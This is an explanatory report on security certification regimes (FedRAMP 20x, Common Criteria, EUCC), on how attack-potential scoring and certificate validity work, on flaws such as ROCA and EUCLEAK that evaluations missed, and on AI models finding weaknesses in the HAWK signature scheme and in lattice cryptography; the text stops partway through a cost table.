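A configuration check compares the service with a statement that the provider wrote. An attacker looks for any way in, including combinations of settings that are each acceptable on their own. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the AI agent broke into an old server. A configuration check would have caught that server only if it had been in the inventory and somebody had set a rule about outdated machines.

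The second script in the database example is a very small attack, since it tries to do something forbidden, but it tries only one route, which the company already knew about. To attack a system continuously, a provider would have to let testers or AI agents choose their own routes and change them as they learned more about the system.

Continuous attack testing also misses some problems. A tester may not notice or care that the company has stopped keeping logs or backups, whereas a configuration check can detect either within days. Test attacks can also disrupt a live service, and their failure doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. A provider that can afford it should use both attack testing and configuration checks.

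FedRAMP 20x requires frequent checks of a service's settings, but not frequent tests of whether anyone can break in. Its vulnerability rules call for "appropriate techniques" and list penetration testing and bug bounties only as examples, alongside scanning and threat intelligence. The older Rev5 route is stricter, requiring penetration testing in every yearly assessment and, for Classes C and D, red-team exercises, in which testers imitate real attackers. In October 2026 FedRAMP added cross-references from the new rules to the old penetration-testing controls, but the new rules still set no interval for such tests. Unless assessors insist on them, a 20x service could have more recent evidence about its settings than a Rev5 service, but older evidence about whether anyone can break in.

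### The pilots and the first full certificates

The first pilot, for the Low level, ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the programme received 26 complete submissions and reviewed 13 of them before the phase ended. The first authorisations came in late July, about two months after submissions opened. Submissions ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing", and FedRAMP concluded that assessors would have to abandon the usual audit, in which they check controls one by one against a minimum.

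The second pilot, for the Moderate level, began in November 2025 after a delay caused by a government shutdown. Participants had to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, authorised the first group on 6 March 2026 and had added six more services by late April. Reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what would count as a failure and when the assessor had read the validation code. However, FedRAMP (2026) reported in its recap that assessors said they did not know how deeply to test or how much to cover. This is a serious gap because the scheme depends on assessors to judge whether the automated checks are any good.

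It is hard to say how much time 20x saves, because FedRAMP has also made the final stage of the older Rev5 route much faster without any automated checks. In fiscal 2025 it cut its final review of Rev5 packages to under 30 days and authorised 131 services by that route, compared with 13 through 20x. It did this by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and making the review less demanding. Reviewers checked whether agencies had the information to judge the risk, whereas earlier reviewers had tried to eliminate all risk.

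The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certificate in autumn 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that on 3 November there were seven Class A certificates and no full certificates in Class B or D. Another 12 services had Class B pilot certificates, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was among those with Class C pilot certificates. Nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but it lacks the data to show this.

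*FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Perplexity's assessor, the company's certificate has no fixed expiry date and depends on continued compliance, including the yearly assessment. Its administrative validity, the period for which the scheme lists it as current, could therefore last indefinitely. This works only if FedRAMP is willing to revoke certificates, and it has at least threatened to. In 2025 it found that warnings about an urgent flaw in Cisco equipment were not reaching providers, because many didn't look after their inboxes. It now sends test messages every quarter. In July 2026, 652 services replied and ten did not. FedRAMP gave those ten about two weeks to submit a plan or lose their certificates.

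Some of the new practice will soon apply to services on the older Rev5 route. The vulnerability rules apply to every certified service from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. FedRAMP now calls the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers run "insufficient", but it still requires automated checks on Rev5 services only once a month. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

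### The objection that 20x automates compliance

A provider could set modest goals and script checks that its service easily passes. It would then send agencies passing results every three days instead of once a year, but the checks would still be a formality.

FedRAMP argues that compliance works badly when a separate department adds it at the end. *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, the draft standard behind the scheme, argues that it is too slow and expensive for engineers to make a change and then wait for another part of the company to audit it. If the checks are built into the tools engineers use to release software, they see a failure while they still remember what they changed. The draft acknowledges that this is extra work, but FedRAMP expects providers to find it useful enough to their business to do it for all their customers, with no separate government version.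 After the second pilot, FedRAMP said the approach had freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security".

This answers the complaint about paperwork well, because a company has to show that its firewall blocks traffic rather than just describe the firewall in a document. It answers the complaint about modest goals less well. The draft defines validation by the "goals and objectives outlined by the provider", so the assessor, whom the provider usually hires, has to notice when the goals are too low. After that, the job falls to FedRAMP, which makes the final decision. FedRAMP hopes to certify thousands of services. It had 28 employees in September 2025, after losing about 50 people and half its budget, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025).

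The programme has mostly published review times and the numbers of submissions and certificates, which can't show whether 20x services are harder to break into. A direct test would be to have the same red team attack a sample of services from each route, without telling the testers which route each service had taken.

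## How Common Criteria rates resistance to attack and limits certificate validity

FedRAMP 20x checks a service's settings every few days but rarely requires anyone to attack it. In a Common Criteria evaluation, by contrast, a laboratory attacks one version of a product, scores how hard each successful attack was, and may then not examine the product again for five years. Time and expertise make up a large part of the score, and AI can easily supply both.

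### What the laboratory examines

Every evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the maker states what the product protects, which threats it faces and which functions counter them. The maker can write its own or follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category such as passport chips or payment terminals. What the evaluators examine, called the target of evaluation, may be only part of what the customer buys, and the laboratory does not have to test against threats that the security target leaves out.

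The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the security functions, checks how the maker develops and delivers the product, and tries to break in. The standard groups this work into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that evaluators examined more evidence in more depth, not necessarily that the product is harder to attack. A separate scale, AVA_VAN (for vulnerability analysis), rates resistance to attack from 1 to 5. Each EAL sets a minimum AVA_VAN level, and the maker can choose a higher one. For the software in passport chips, Eurosmart gives the legal minimum as EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, although EAL4 alone requires only AVA_VAN.3.

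Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). At the lowest level, AVA_VAN.1, they search public sources for known weaknesses. From level 2 upwards, they also search the maker's documents for new weaknesses, more methodically at each higher level. They then try the promising attacks, acting as an attacker of a given strength.

| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if a working attack scores |
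|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 9 or less |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 13 or less |
| 4 | Moderate | 19 or less |
| 5 | High | 24 or less |

### Scoring an attack

The score is the attack potential, and it is a simple sum of points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
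| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Suppose the evaluators find an attack that takes an expert (6 points) two months (7). It requires only public information about the product (0), less than a day's access to it, which counts as easy (1), and specialised equipment, such as a tool for measuring power consumption (4). The total is 18, which the methodology classes as moderate. Only an attacker of at least moderate strength can break the product, so it passes at AVA_VAN.1, 2 and 3 and fails at 4 and 5. Its maker can sell it with an AVA_VAN.3 certificate and leave the flaw in as a residual vulnerability.

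Now suppose AI lets a proficient person carry out the same attack in a week. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. The score falls to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9, which is basic, and the product no longer meets any AVA_VAN level, even though its code hasn't changed.

| What AI changes | Score | Attack potential | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | Moderate | 1, 2 and 3 |
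| Expertise only | 15 | Moderate | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Time only | 12 | Enhanced-basic | 1 and 2 |
| Time and expertise | 9 | Basic | None |
| Time, expertise and equipment | 5 | Basic | None |

The last row applies when the specialised equipment is software. The methodology classes both long attack programs and power analysis tools as specialised equipment, but AI can supply only the programs.

Small judgements can change the outcome. If the proficient attacker needed two weeks instead of one, the score would be 10 and the product would keep AVA_VAN.2. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose figures between those in the table. It also states that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may together justify a lower rating. Two competent laboratories could therefore disagree about whether AI had caused the product to lose AVA_VAN.2,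 its last remaining level, but they would probably agree that the attack had become much easier.

### Where AI fits into the five factors

The methodology has no entry for AI, but its definitions of equipment cover it fairly well. Equipment is standard if attackers can readily get it, for instance by download, and bespoke if it is very expensive or its distribution is restricted. On a plain reading, a model that anyone can subscribe to is standard and adds no points, while a restricted model such as Mythos Preview is bespoke and brings the equipment score to 7. The illustrative attack would then score 12 while only a restricted model could speed it up. Once an AI company released an equally capable model to the public, the score would drop to 9, and the product could lose its remaining levels that day.

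AI doesn't reduce every kind of delay. In one of the methodology's examples, a terminal accepts pass numbers of at least four different digits. There are 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 5,040 such four-digit numbers, or 5,026 without the 14 simple sequences. The terminal's lockout allows about 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs roughly 42 hours on average to find the right number. AI may be better at guessing which numbers people pick, but it can't make the terminal accept guesses faster.

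In other cases, working faster lets an attacker carry out an attack that was previously impossible. If a system replaces a key every week and an attack on the key takes two weeks, the methodology treats the attack as unworkable. An attacker who uses AI to finish in five days has two days left to use the key.

Secrecy about the design can add 11 points to an attack's rating, and difficult access another 10. Together they would put the attack in the high category even if it scored zero for time, expertise and equipment. Makers of networked products can't count on these points, because access is usually easy and AI can help work out a program's design from the program itself.

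According to a note from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, evaluators in an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation don't consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. They have to report residual weaknesses only if the next category of attacker, enhanced-basic, could exploit them. The attack that scored 18 would therefore not appear in the evaluation records. If AI later lowered its score to 9, the laboratory would have no earlier entry to rescore.

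### Smartcards have their own table

Smartcards are scored with their own table instead of the general one. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the two. The smartcard table gives separate points for identifying an attack (working it out for the first time) and for exploiting it (repeating it on another card). For the top rating, the easiest successful attack must score at least 31, compared with 25 in the general table. An attack that scored 18 on the smartcard scale would show resistance only to basic attackers. Scores from the two tables are not interchangeable, so the illustration above can't be used to infer the rating of Infineon's chips.

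Scoring identification and exploitation separately makes the effect of AI easier to see. AI helps mainly with identification, while exploitation can still require bespoke equipment, which in the smartcard method means equipment costing more than €200,000. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out a separate method for devices that keep their secrets inside a protective enclosure.

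Software is harder to rate. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and their software, and reports that evaluators use the smartcard method where it was never meant to be used because there are few accepted alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks and hardly considers attacks that combine several weaknesses. But connected devices mostly face remote attacks, and an attacker who can repeat one across many devices does far more damage than someone who opens a single card.

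The group is working on a method for software. Its draft defines resistance to "low" attacks as resistance to someone with little expertise and limited time who uses public tools and feeds the product random inputs. "Advance" attacks require high expertise and significant time to build better tools. The group lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time an attack takes. It may also belong under expertise, because an agent that builds its own tools could give a novice methods that the draft assigns only to the strongest attackers.

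### Technically valid only when issued

Common Criteria certificates used to have no expiry date. A certificate stayed on the list of certified products unless somebody withdrew it, and buyers could not tell from the list whether the product still suited its purpose. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), where the countries that recognise each other's certificates settle technical matters, limited the certificates' validity from 1 June 2019.

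CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) gives the most direct official answer to what an old certificate means. It separates technical validity, which is whether the product still resists attack, from administrative validity, which is how long the certificate stays listed. It states that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance". Technical validity can't be given a period because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Users decide whether to keep using the product.

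Administrative validity lasts five years by default, though the CCDB can set a different period for particular protection profiles. The certificate then moves to an archive and no longer counts as valid. The CCDB chose five years to balance the needs of certification bodies and businesses. It did not base the figure on how long products withstand attacks, so faster attackers don't undermine its reasoning, but they make the period less useful to a buyer who takes it as a sign that the product is safe.

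An evaluation still counts as evidence the day after it ends, although the board is right that nobody can calculate an expiry date for resistance to attack. A higher level also leaves more room for attack scores to fall. The illustrative use of AI above took nine points off an attack. If the easiest attack on an AVA_VAN.5 product scored 25 and lost nine points, it would score 16, and the product would still meet AVA_VAN.3. A buyer who needs AVA_VAN.3 for several years could buy a product certified at level 5 and treat the difference as a reserve. The reserve is hard to measure because the level alone doesn't show how close the product came to failing; at AVA_VAN.3, for example, the easiest attack might have scored 14 or 19.

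### How re-assessment extends a certificate

CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) defines three ways to bring a certificate up to date, only two of which involve new attacks.

- Maintenance covers minor changes to the product. The maker analyses the effect of each change, and the certifier decides whether the certificate can cover the new version.
- Re-evaluation covers major changes. The laboratory examines the changed product, reusing whatever still applies from the first evaluation, and the certifier issues a new certificate.
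- Re-assessment covers an unchanged product in a world where attacks have changed.

Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since certification. So a product can have a maintenance report from last month and a vulnerability analysis from three years ago, and a buyer who looks only at the latest date will overestimate how recent the evidence is.

In a re-assessment, the laboratory that did the original work rescores its list of potential weaknesses, since the time or skill an attack needs may have fallen. It can run new penetration tests on weaknesses it previously accepted as residual, and it searches public sources for new weaknesses. This is the right procedure for the problem AI poses. If the laboratory recorded the illustrative attack at 18, it can now record it at 9 and fail the product. However, the security target stays the same, so a re-assessment can't add a threat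 that the maker left out.

The effect on the certificate depends on whether the holder agrees to publish the report.

| Result | Holder publishes the report | Holder keeps the report private |
|---|---|---|
| The product still meets its level | The certificate is extended | Nothing changes |
| The product no longer meets its level | The certificate keeps its original expiry date, and the level now reached becomes public | The certificate moves to the archive |

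This arrangement gives holders a reason to publish even bad results. Japan's certification body has stricter rules, set out in IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. Holders must choose between a public and a private result when they apply, before they know the outcome, and can't switch from private to public afterwards. They must apply at least three months before the certificate expires, and a good published result extends its validity for five years from the day the re-assessment ends.

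After the failure is published, the scheme still lists the certificate as current, even though the product is publicly known to have fallen below its certified level. A buyer who checks only the expiry date would miss this. The bigger weakness is that re-assessment is voluntary under these rules, so a holder who suspects that the product would fail can let the certificate run for its full five years without asking for one.

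The CCDB has revised its continuity rules since 2021, and *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, relies on a version from February 2024. IPA still showed the same four outcomes in September 2025. The move to the 2022 edition of the standard also limits re-assessment. Under the transition policy on the Common Criteria website, holders of certificates based on the previous edition can start a re-assessment only within two years of the original certification. If a product was certified in early 2024, its holder had until early 2026 to start extending the certificate this way, three years before the certificate expires.

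Eurosmart describes a typical case in which a state starts issuing passports one year after the chip's software was certified, keeps issuing passports with that software for three years, and makes each passport valid for ten. The last passports expire 14 years after certification, so the certificate would need two five-year extensions to cover them.

### What the EU scheme adds

In February 2025 a single scheme, EUCC, replaced the national Common Criteria schemes of EU member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets its rules, described here as they stood in January 2025, after the first amendment. EUCC uses the same methodology but sorts products into two assurance levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5. Makers can't certify their own products.

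The certifier sets a certificate's validity period to suit the product, up to five years. A longer period requires prior approval from the national cybersecurity authority, which must then notify a group of its European counterparts.

EUCC differs most from the older arrangements in what happens after a certificate is issued. The holder must watch for vulnerabilities in the product and in any component it depends on. The certifier must monitor complaints and vulnerability reports about the products it has certified. The national authority supervises both and must sample at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen based on risk. It can have the certifier and the laboratory re-assess a sampled product against current attacks, even if the holder has not requested it.

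If authorities sampled certificates at random at the minimum rate of 4% a year, each would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of being sampled at least once in five years. Authorities don't choose at random, so risky products should be more likely to be sampled. Still, most certificates could run their full term without a laboratory attacking the product again. Eurosmart had expected more, writing in 2020 that all certified products would undergo regular surveillance and that a valid certificate would mean the product was still secure. ROCA, a flaw found in certified chips in 2017, had made passport authorities eager for such a guarantee. The regulation doesn't provide one, but it gives authorities the power to check certified products.

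When the holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the effect on the certified product and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. If the flaw probably affects the product's conformity, the holder sends a report to the certifier or the authority. What follows depends on the score:

1. If only an attacker stronger than the certified level could exploit the flaw, it counts as residual. The certificate stands, and the holder must keep watching the flaw in case the product's surroundings change.
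2. If a weaker attacker could exploit it and a repair is possible, the holder proposes one and the certifier reviews the certificate.
3. If a weaker attacker could exploit it and no repair is possible, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

After a review, the certifier can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a longer validity period or a different scope. In the meantime, it can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a total of one year. A suspended certificate remains legally valid, but the holder must stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers about the suspension and the reasons for it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

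Under these rules, easier attacks could lead to the end of a certificate. If AI made a residual flaw exploitable by a basic attacker, a new calculation would move it from the first case to the second or third. However, the European Commission does not oblige anyone to repeat the calculation when attackers in general improve. The duty to analyse starts with information about a particular vulnerability, which the release of a stronger AI model does not provide. Certifiers may review a certificate for any "justified reasons", so they could ask laboratories to rescore the residual flaws they have recorded after such a release. That would take far less work than a full re-assessment, because the laboratory already has the list.

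### Revisions in 2026

ISO/IEC (2026) has issued a new edition of the evaluation methodology, but the January 2025 version of the EUCC regulation refers to the 2022 edition, which the table above uses. The working group behind the standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), reported in March that it had started projects on evaluating AI functions under Common Criteria and on applying attack potential to deep learning. Both projects concern products that contain AI. GlobalPlatform's work on software ratings comes closer to addressing the separate problem of ordinary products that face attackers who use AI.

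In 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU Cybersecurity Act, the law under which EUCC operates. The five-year limit, the 4% sample and the 42-day suspension are in the implementing regulation, which the Commission can amend separately, as it did in December 2024.

### Does the certificate discourage patching?

EUCC requires every product sold as certified to be strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined, so a small update can still leave a product without its certificate, as in CCUF's example. Critics can fairly object that this rewards a maker for leaving a known flaw in place. A government department that is allowed to buy only certified products might have to install the vulnerable version.

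The strict rule makes sense because a patch can introduce a new flaw or break a defence that the laboratory tested, and the laboratory can't vouch for code it has never seen. The CCDB notes that a bug fix may be a minor or a major change, and that several minor changes can add up to a major one. In Japan, a maker that uses maintenance repeatedly must compare the latest version with both the previous version and the one originally certified.

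The EUCC handles patches by certifying the patching process together with the product. The laboratory checks in advance how the maker develops patches and how the product installs them. After that, the maker can use the process in three situations, and must notify the certifier or send the patch to the laboratory within five working days.

| What the patch changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only parts outside the target of evaluation | The maker reports the patch, and the certificate stays the same |
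| Something minor that the parties agreed on in advance | The laboratory reviews the patch, and the certifier updates the certificate |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | The maker can release the patch at once while the laboratory re-evaluates the product |

Under the last row, customers can fix a critical flaw without waiting for paperwork, which removes the worst form of the objection. This applies only if the maker included a patching process in the original certification, which is optional. A non-critical flaw that needs a major change to the product still has to go through an ordinary review. For a product connected to a network, installing the patch is usually safer, even when it puts the product outside its certificate, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Purchasing rules should therefore allow for patches that take a product outside its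 certificate.

AI may find flaws in certified products faster than laboratories can evaluate the repairs. If models find critical flaws in these products at anything like the rate at which Mythos Preview found them in other software, makers will be able to ship repairs immediately, but each repair will still need a re-evaluation. Until that is complete, customers will be running code that no laboratory has finished examining.

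## Flaws that expert evaluation missed in certified chips and a signature scheme

A laboratory that attacks a product finds only some of its weaknesses, and the certified product reaches customers with the rest. To estimate how often this happens, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compares 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of published vulnerabilities.

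### Published flaws in certified products

The certificates and the database have no ID numbers in common, so the researchers wrote software to match products by name. For each certificate, the software searched for a database entry with the same maker, major and minor version numbers, and a very similar title. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

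The software found a database entry for 684 certificates and at least one vulnerability for 362 of them (88 active, 274 archived). Those 362 are 7% of all the certificates and 53% of those with an entry. As an estimate of the share of certified products with flaws, 7% is too low, because a product can have flaws without appearing in the database. The 53% is probably too high, because a product often gets an entry only once somebody reports a flaw in it.

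Most of the vulnerabilities (59%) became public after the product's certification date. Since a certificate covers one fixed version, most of these flaws must have been present but undetected when the product was certified. In 40% of cases, the flaw became public while the certificate was still valid.

The remaining 41% were public before certification. They reflect worse on the laboratories if the certified products still contained them, but a maker may have patched a flaw without changing the version number, and the published documents rarely show whether it did. In at least one case, a maintenance update three years after certification fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued.

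The most common weaknesses were ordinary programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check input, and were similar to those in open-source software. AI models now find many errors like these, so the share of certified products with known flaws will probably rise.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products evaluated more strictly had fewer or milder flaws. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products evaluated at higher levels tended to have fewer or milder flaws.

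| What the level measures | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |

Products certified at a higher level therefore tend to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the link with severity strong, which overstates it, since a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. The correlation also doesn't prove that evaluation made the flaws less severe, because makers who aim for a high level may write better code to begin with or sell simpler products.

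These figures leave out smartcards, the products that laboratories attack hardest. The researchers excluded them because the smartcard industry doesn't rely on the public database to report flaws, and the software matched only two flaws to smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. The researchers also counted flaws in any part of a product, including parts that the evaluation didn't cover. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. A flaw in the camera's network connection would count in the study, although the laboratory probably never tested for it.

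### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

One of the two smartcard flaws was ROCA, which researchers made public in 2017. It was in the software that Infineon's chips used to generate RSA keys. The card keeps a private RSA key for signing, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Infineon's software picked the secret numbers behind the keys in too regular a pattern, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one without touching the card.

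Estonia's identity cards contained one of these chips, and Estonians used the cards to vote online. The researchers who found the flaw told Infineon first. Large users were then supposed to hear about it before the public did, either from their card suppliers or through confidential memos between the bodies responsible for electronic identity in the EU.

One such memo, from an affected Austrian e-health provider, went to all EU member states on 20 June 2017. It listed two card products, mentioned a weakness in the "asymmetric crypto library", and named the company that had assembled the platform, but not Infineon. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government learned of the vulnerability only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections.

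The researchers later tried to work out from the certificates alone whether the memo could have warned Estonia.

1. They looked up the certificates of the two products in the memo.
2. Those certificates referred to two certified Infineon chips, both with version 1.02.013 of the company's RSA library as an optional part.
3. More than 100 other certificates referred to those two chips, but the one for Estonia's cards did not. Estonia had a different certified chip with the same library.
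4. To find Estonia's certificate, they had to start again from every chip that contained that version of the library.

The last step requires somebody to realise that the fault lies in the library, not the chip. An expert who read the memo closely might have realised this, but software that only follows references from one certificate to the next would have missed the Estonian case.

The confusion continued after publication. The entry in the US database gave the exact version of the library but listed mostly laptops with Infineon security chips and left out the smartcards. A search of the Common Criteria website for the version number finds 32 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that refer to those 16, though a reference doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable.

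A retest trigger would not have helped Estonia much, because a holder can't ask for a new evaluation until it knows a flaw affects its product. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certificates carry unambiguous identifiers and machine-readable information about the products they cover. A list of software components with version numbers would have let Estonia check its cards in minutes.

### EUCLEAK, a leak that about 80 evaluations missed

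In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab disclosed a timing leak, also in Infineon's cryptographic library. He estimates that it had been in the company's secure chips for more than 14 years. During that time, laboratories carried out about 80 evaluations of the affected chips at or near the top of the AVA_VAN scale.

The flaw concerns ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number and uses it in a calculation called a modular inversion. On Infineon's chips, the time this calculation took depended on the numbers involved. An attacker who recovers the secret number behind one signature can calculate the chip's permanent key.

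Roche demonstrated the attack by making a working copy of a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to websites. He first studied a smartcard with a similar chip, on which he could run his own programs, until he understood how Infineon's software worked. He then held a probe close to the YubiKey's chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. The calculations took about 24 hours, and Roche thinks better software could reduce this to less than one hour.

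Unlike ROCA, the attack requires physical access to the device and expensive equipment. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect against fake login pages, a far more common danger.

If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much smaller or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent. The laboratories examined the same library, and they can reuse earlier results under Common Criteria. They also tend to look for attacks already described, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm Infineon used. Eighty certificates for products that share a component may therefore provide little more evidence of security than the first few.

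The laboratories had some warning. In 2019 researchers disclosed two sets of timing attacks on ECDSA, called Minerva and TPM-Fail, which affected certified products from other makers. In the Minerva case, the supplier of a certified cryptographic library offered secure functions and fast ones, and stated in its security target that the fast ones lacked protection against some attacks of this type. The maker of a certified smartcard that used the library probably chose the fast ones by mistake.

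Yubico released firmware without the flaw in May 2024, four months before Roche published, but owners can't install it on a YubiKey they already have. Infineon continued to obtain certificates, including one from the BSI in July 2025, ten months after Roche's paper. A new certificate doesn't fix vulnerable chips already in use. Roche lists electronic passports among the products that may contain the flawed library, though he had not tested any.

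### How an AI model found a flaw in HAWK

Human specialists found both of these chip flaws. In July 2026 Anthropic published a flaw that an AI model, Mythos Preview, had found in the mathematics of a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and ECDSA if anyone builds a large enough one.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard. Nobody had certified it and no deployed product used it, so the discovery doesn't count against any certificate. It is relevant to the expert review that certificates depend on, because a laboratory testing a chip usually assumes that a standard algorithm is sound. The BSI, for instance, did not rate the encryption algorithms in the Infineon chips it certified.

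NIST called for new signature schemes in 2022. According to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), it received 50 submissions by the June 2023 deadline and accepted 40 for the first round and 14 for the second. The review is public, and anyone may try to break a candidate. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, a message to the project's mailing list, NIST employee Liu (2025) encouraged people to attack the schemes and look for errors in their security proofs.

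On 14 May 2026, after an 18-month second round, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). In a mailing-list discussion, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's reservation that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions", which experts still had to understand better.

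Within weeks Anthropic showed HAWK's designers an attack. HAWK's keys come from a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that it lets an attacker search for the key in about half as many dimensions.

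HAWK would therefore need keys twice as large for the same security. For HAWK-256, its smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). But doubling the keys removed much of HAWK's appeal, because NIST already had lattice-based standards and wanted another such scheme only if it was clearly more efficient or offered substantial extra security.

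The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and convinced the first. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management.

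Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Qtonic Quantum, a company that writes about quantum security, puts the time between publication and withdrawal at 17 hours, but points out that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July.

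The two years of review were still useful. NIST holds these competitions to find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and candidates have failed late before. Human researchers found an attack on one of them, SIKE, that a laptop could run in an hour. Mythos Preview also built on a proof that human experts had published, but it made the search for flaws cheaper. A government, a bank or a criminal group can spend $100,000 and 60 hours on a search far more easily than it can hire a team of lattice specialists.

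Schemes that have had more scrutiny seem to hold up better. Mythos Preview also attacked AES, the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001 and that cryptographers have studied more than almost any other. It made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but only against a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and the attack is still completely impractical. Newer and less studied schemes did worse. The Hacker News reports that in a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 schemes at full strength.

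### The November 2026 lattice results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST's main standards for protection against quantum computers. Two computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is used for signatures. Both rely on lattices and, unlike HAWK, are already in use. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method.

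On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of such systems. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. The same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

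The panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The discovery matters because the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice's components than cryptographers had believed possible.

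An attack like this can be a theoretical breakthrough but have no practical use. Suppose, for example, that an old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/2) operations and a new one takes *n*^(20 log₂ *n*).

| Size *n* | Cost of the old attack | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

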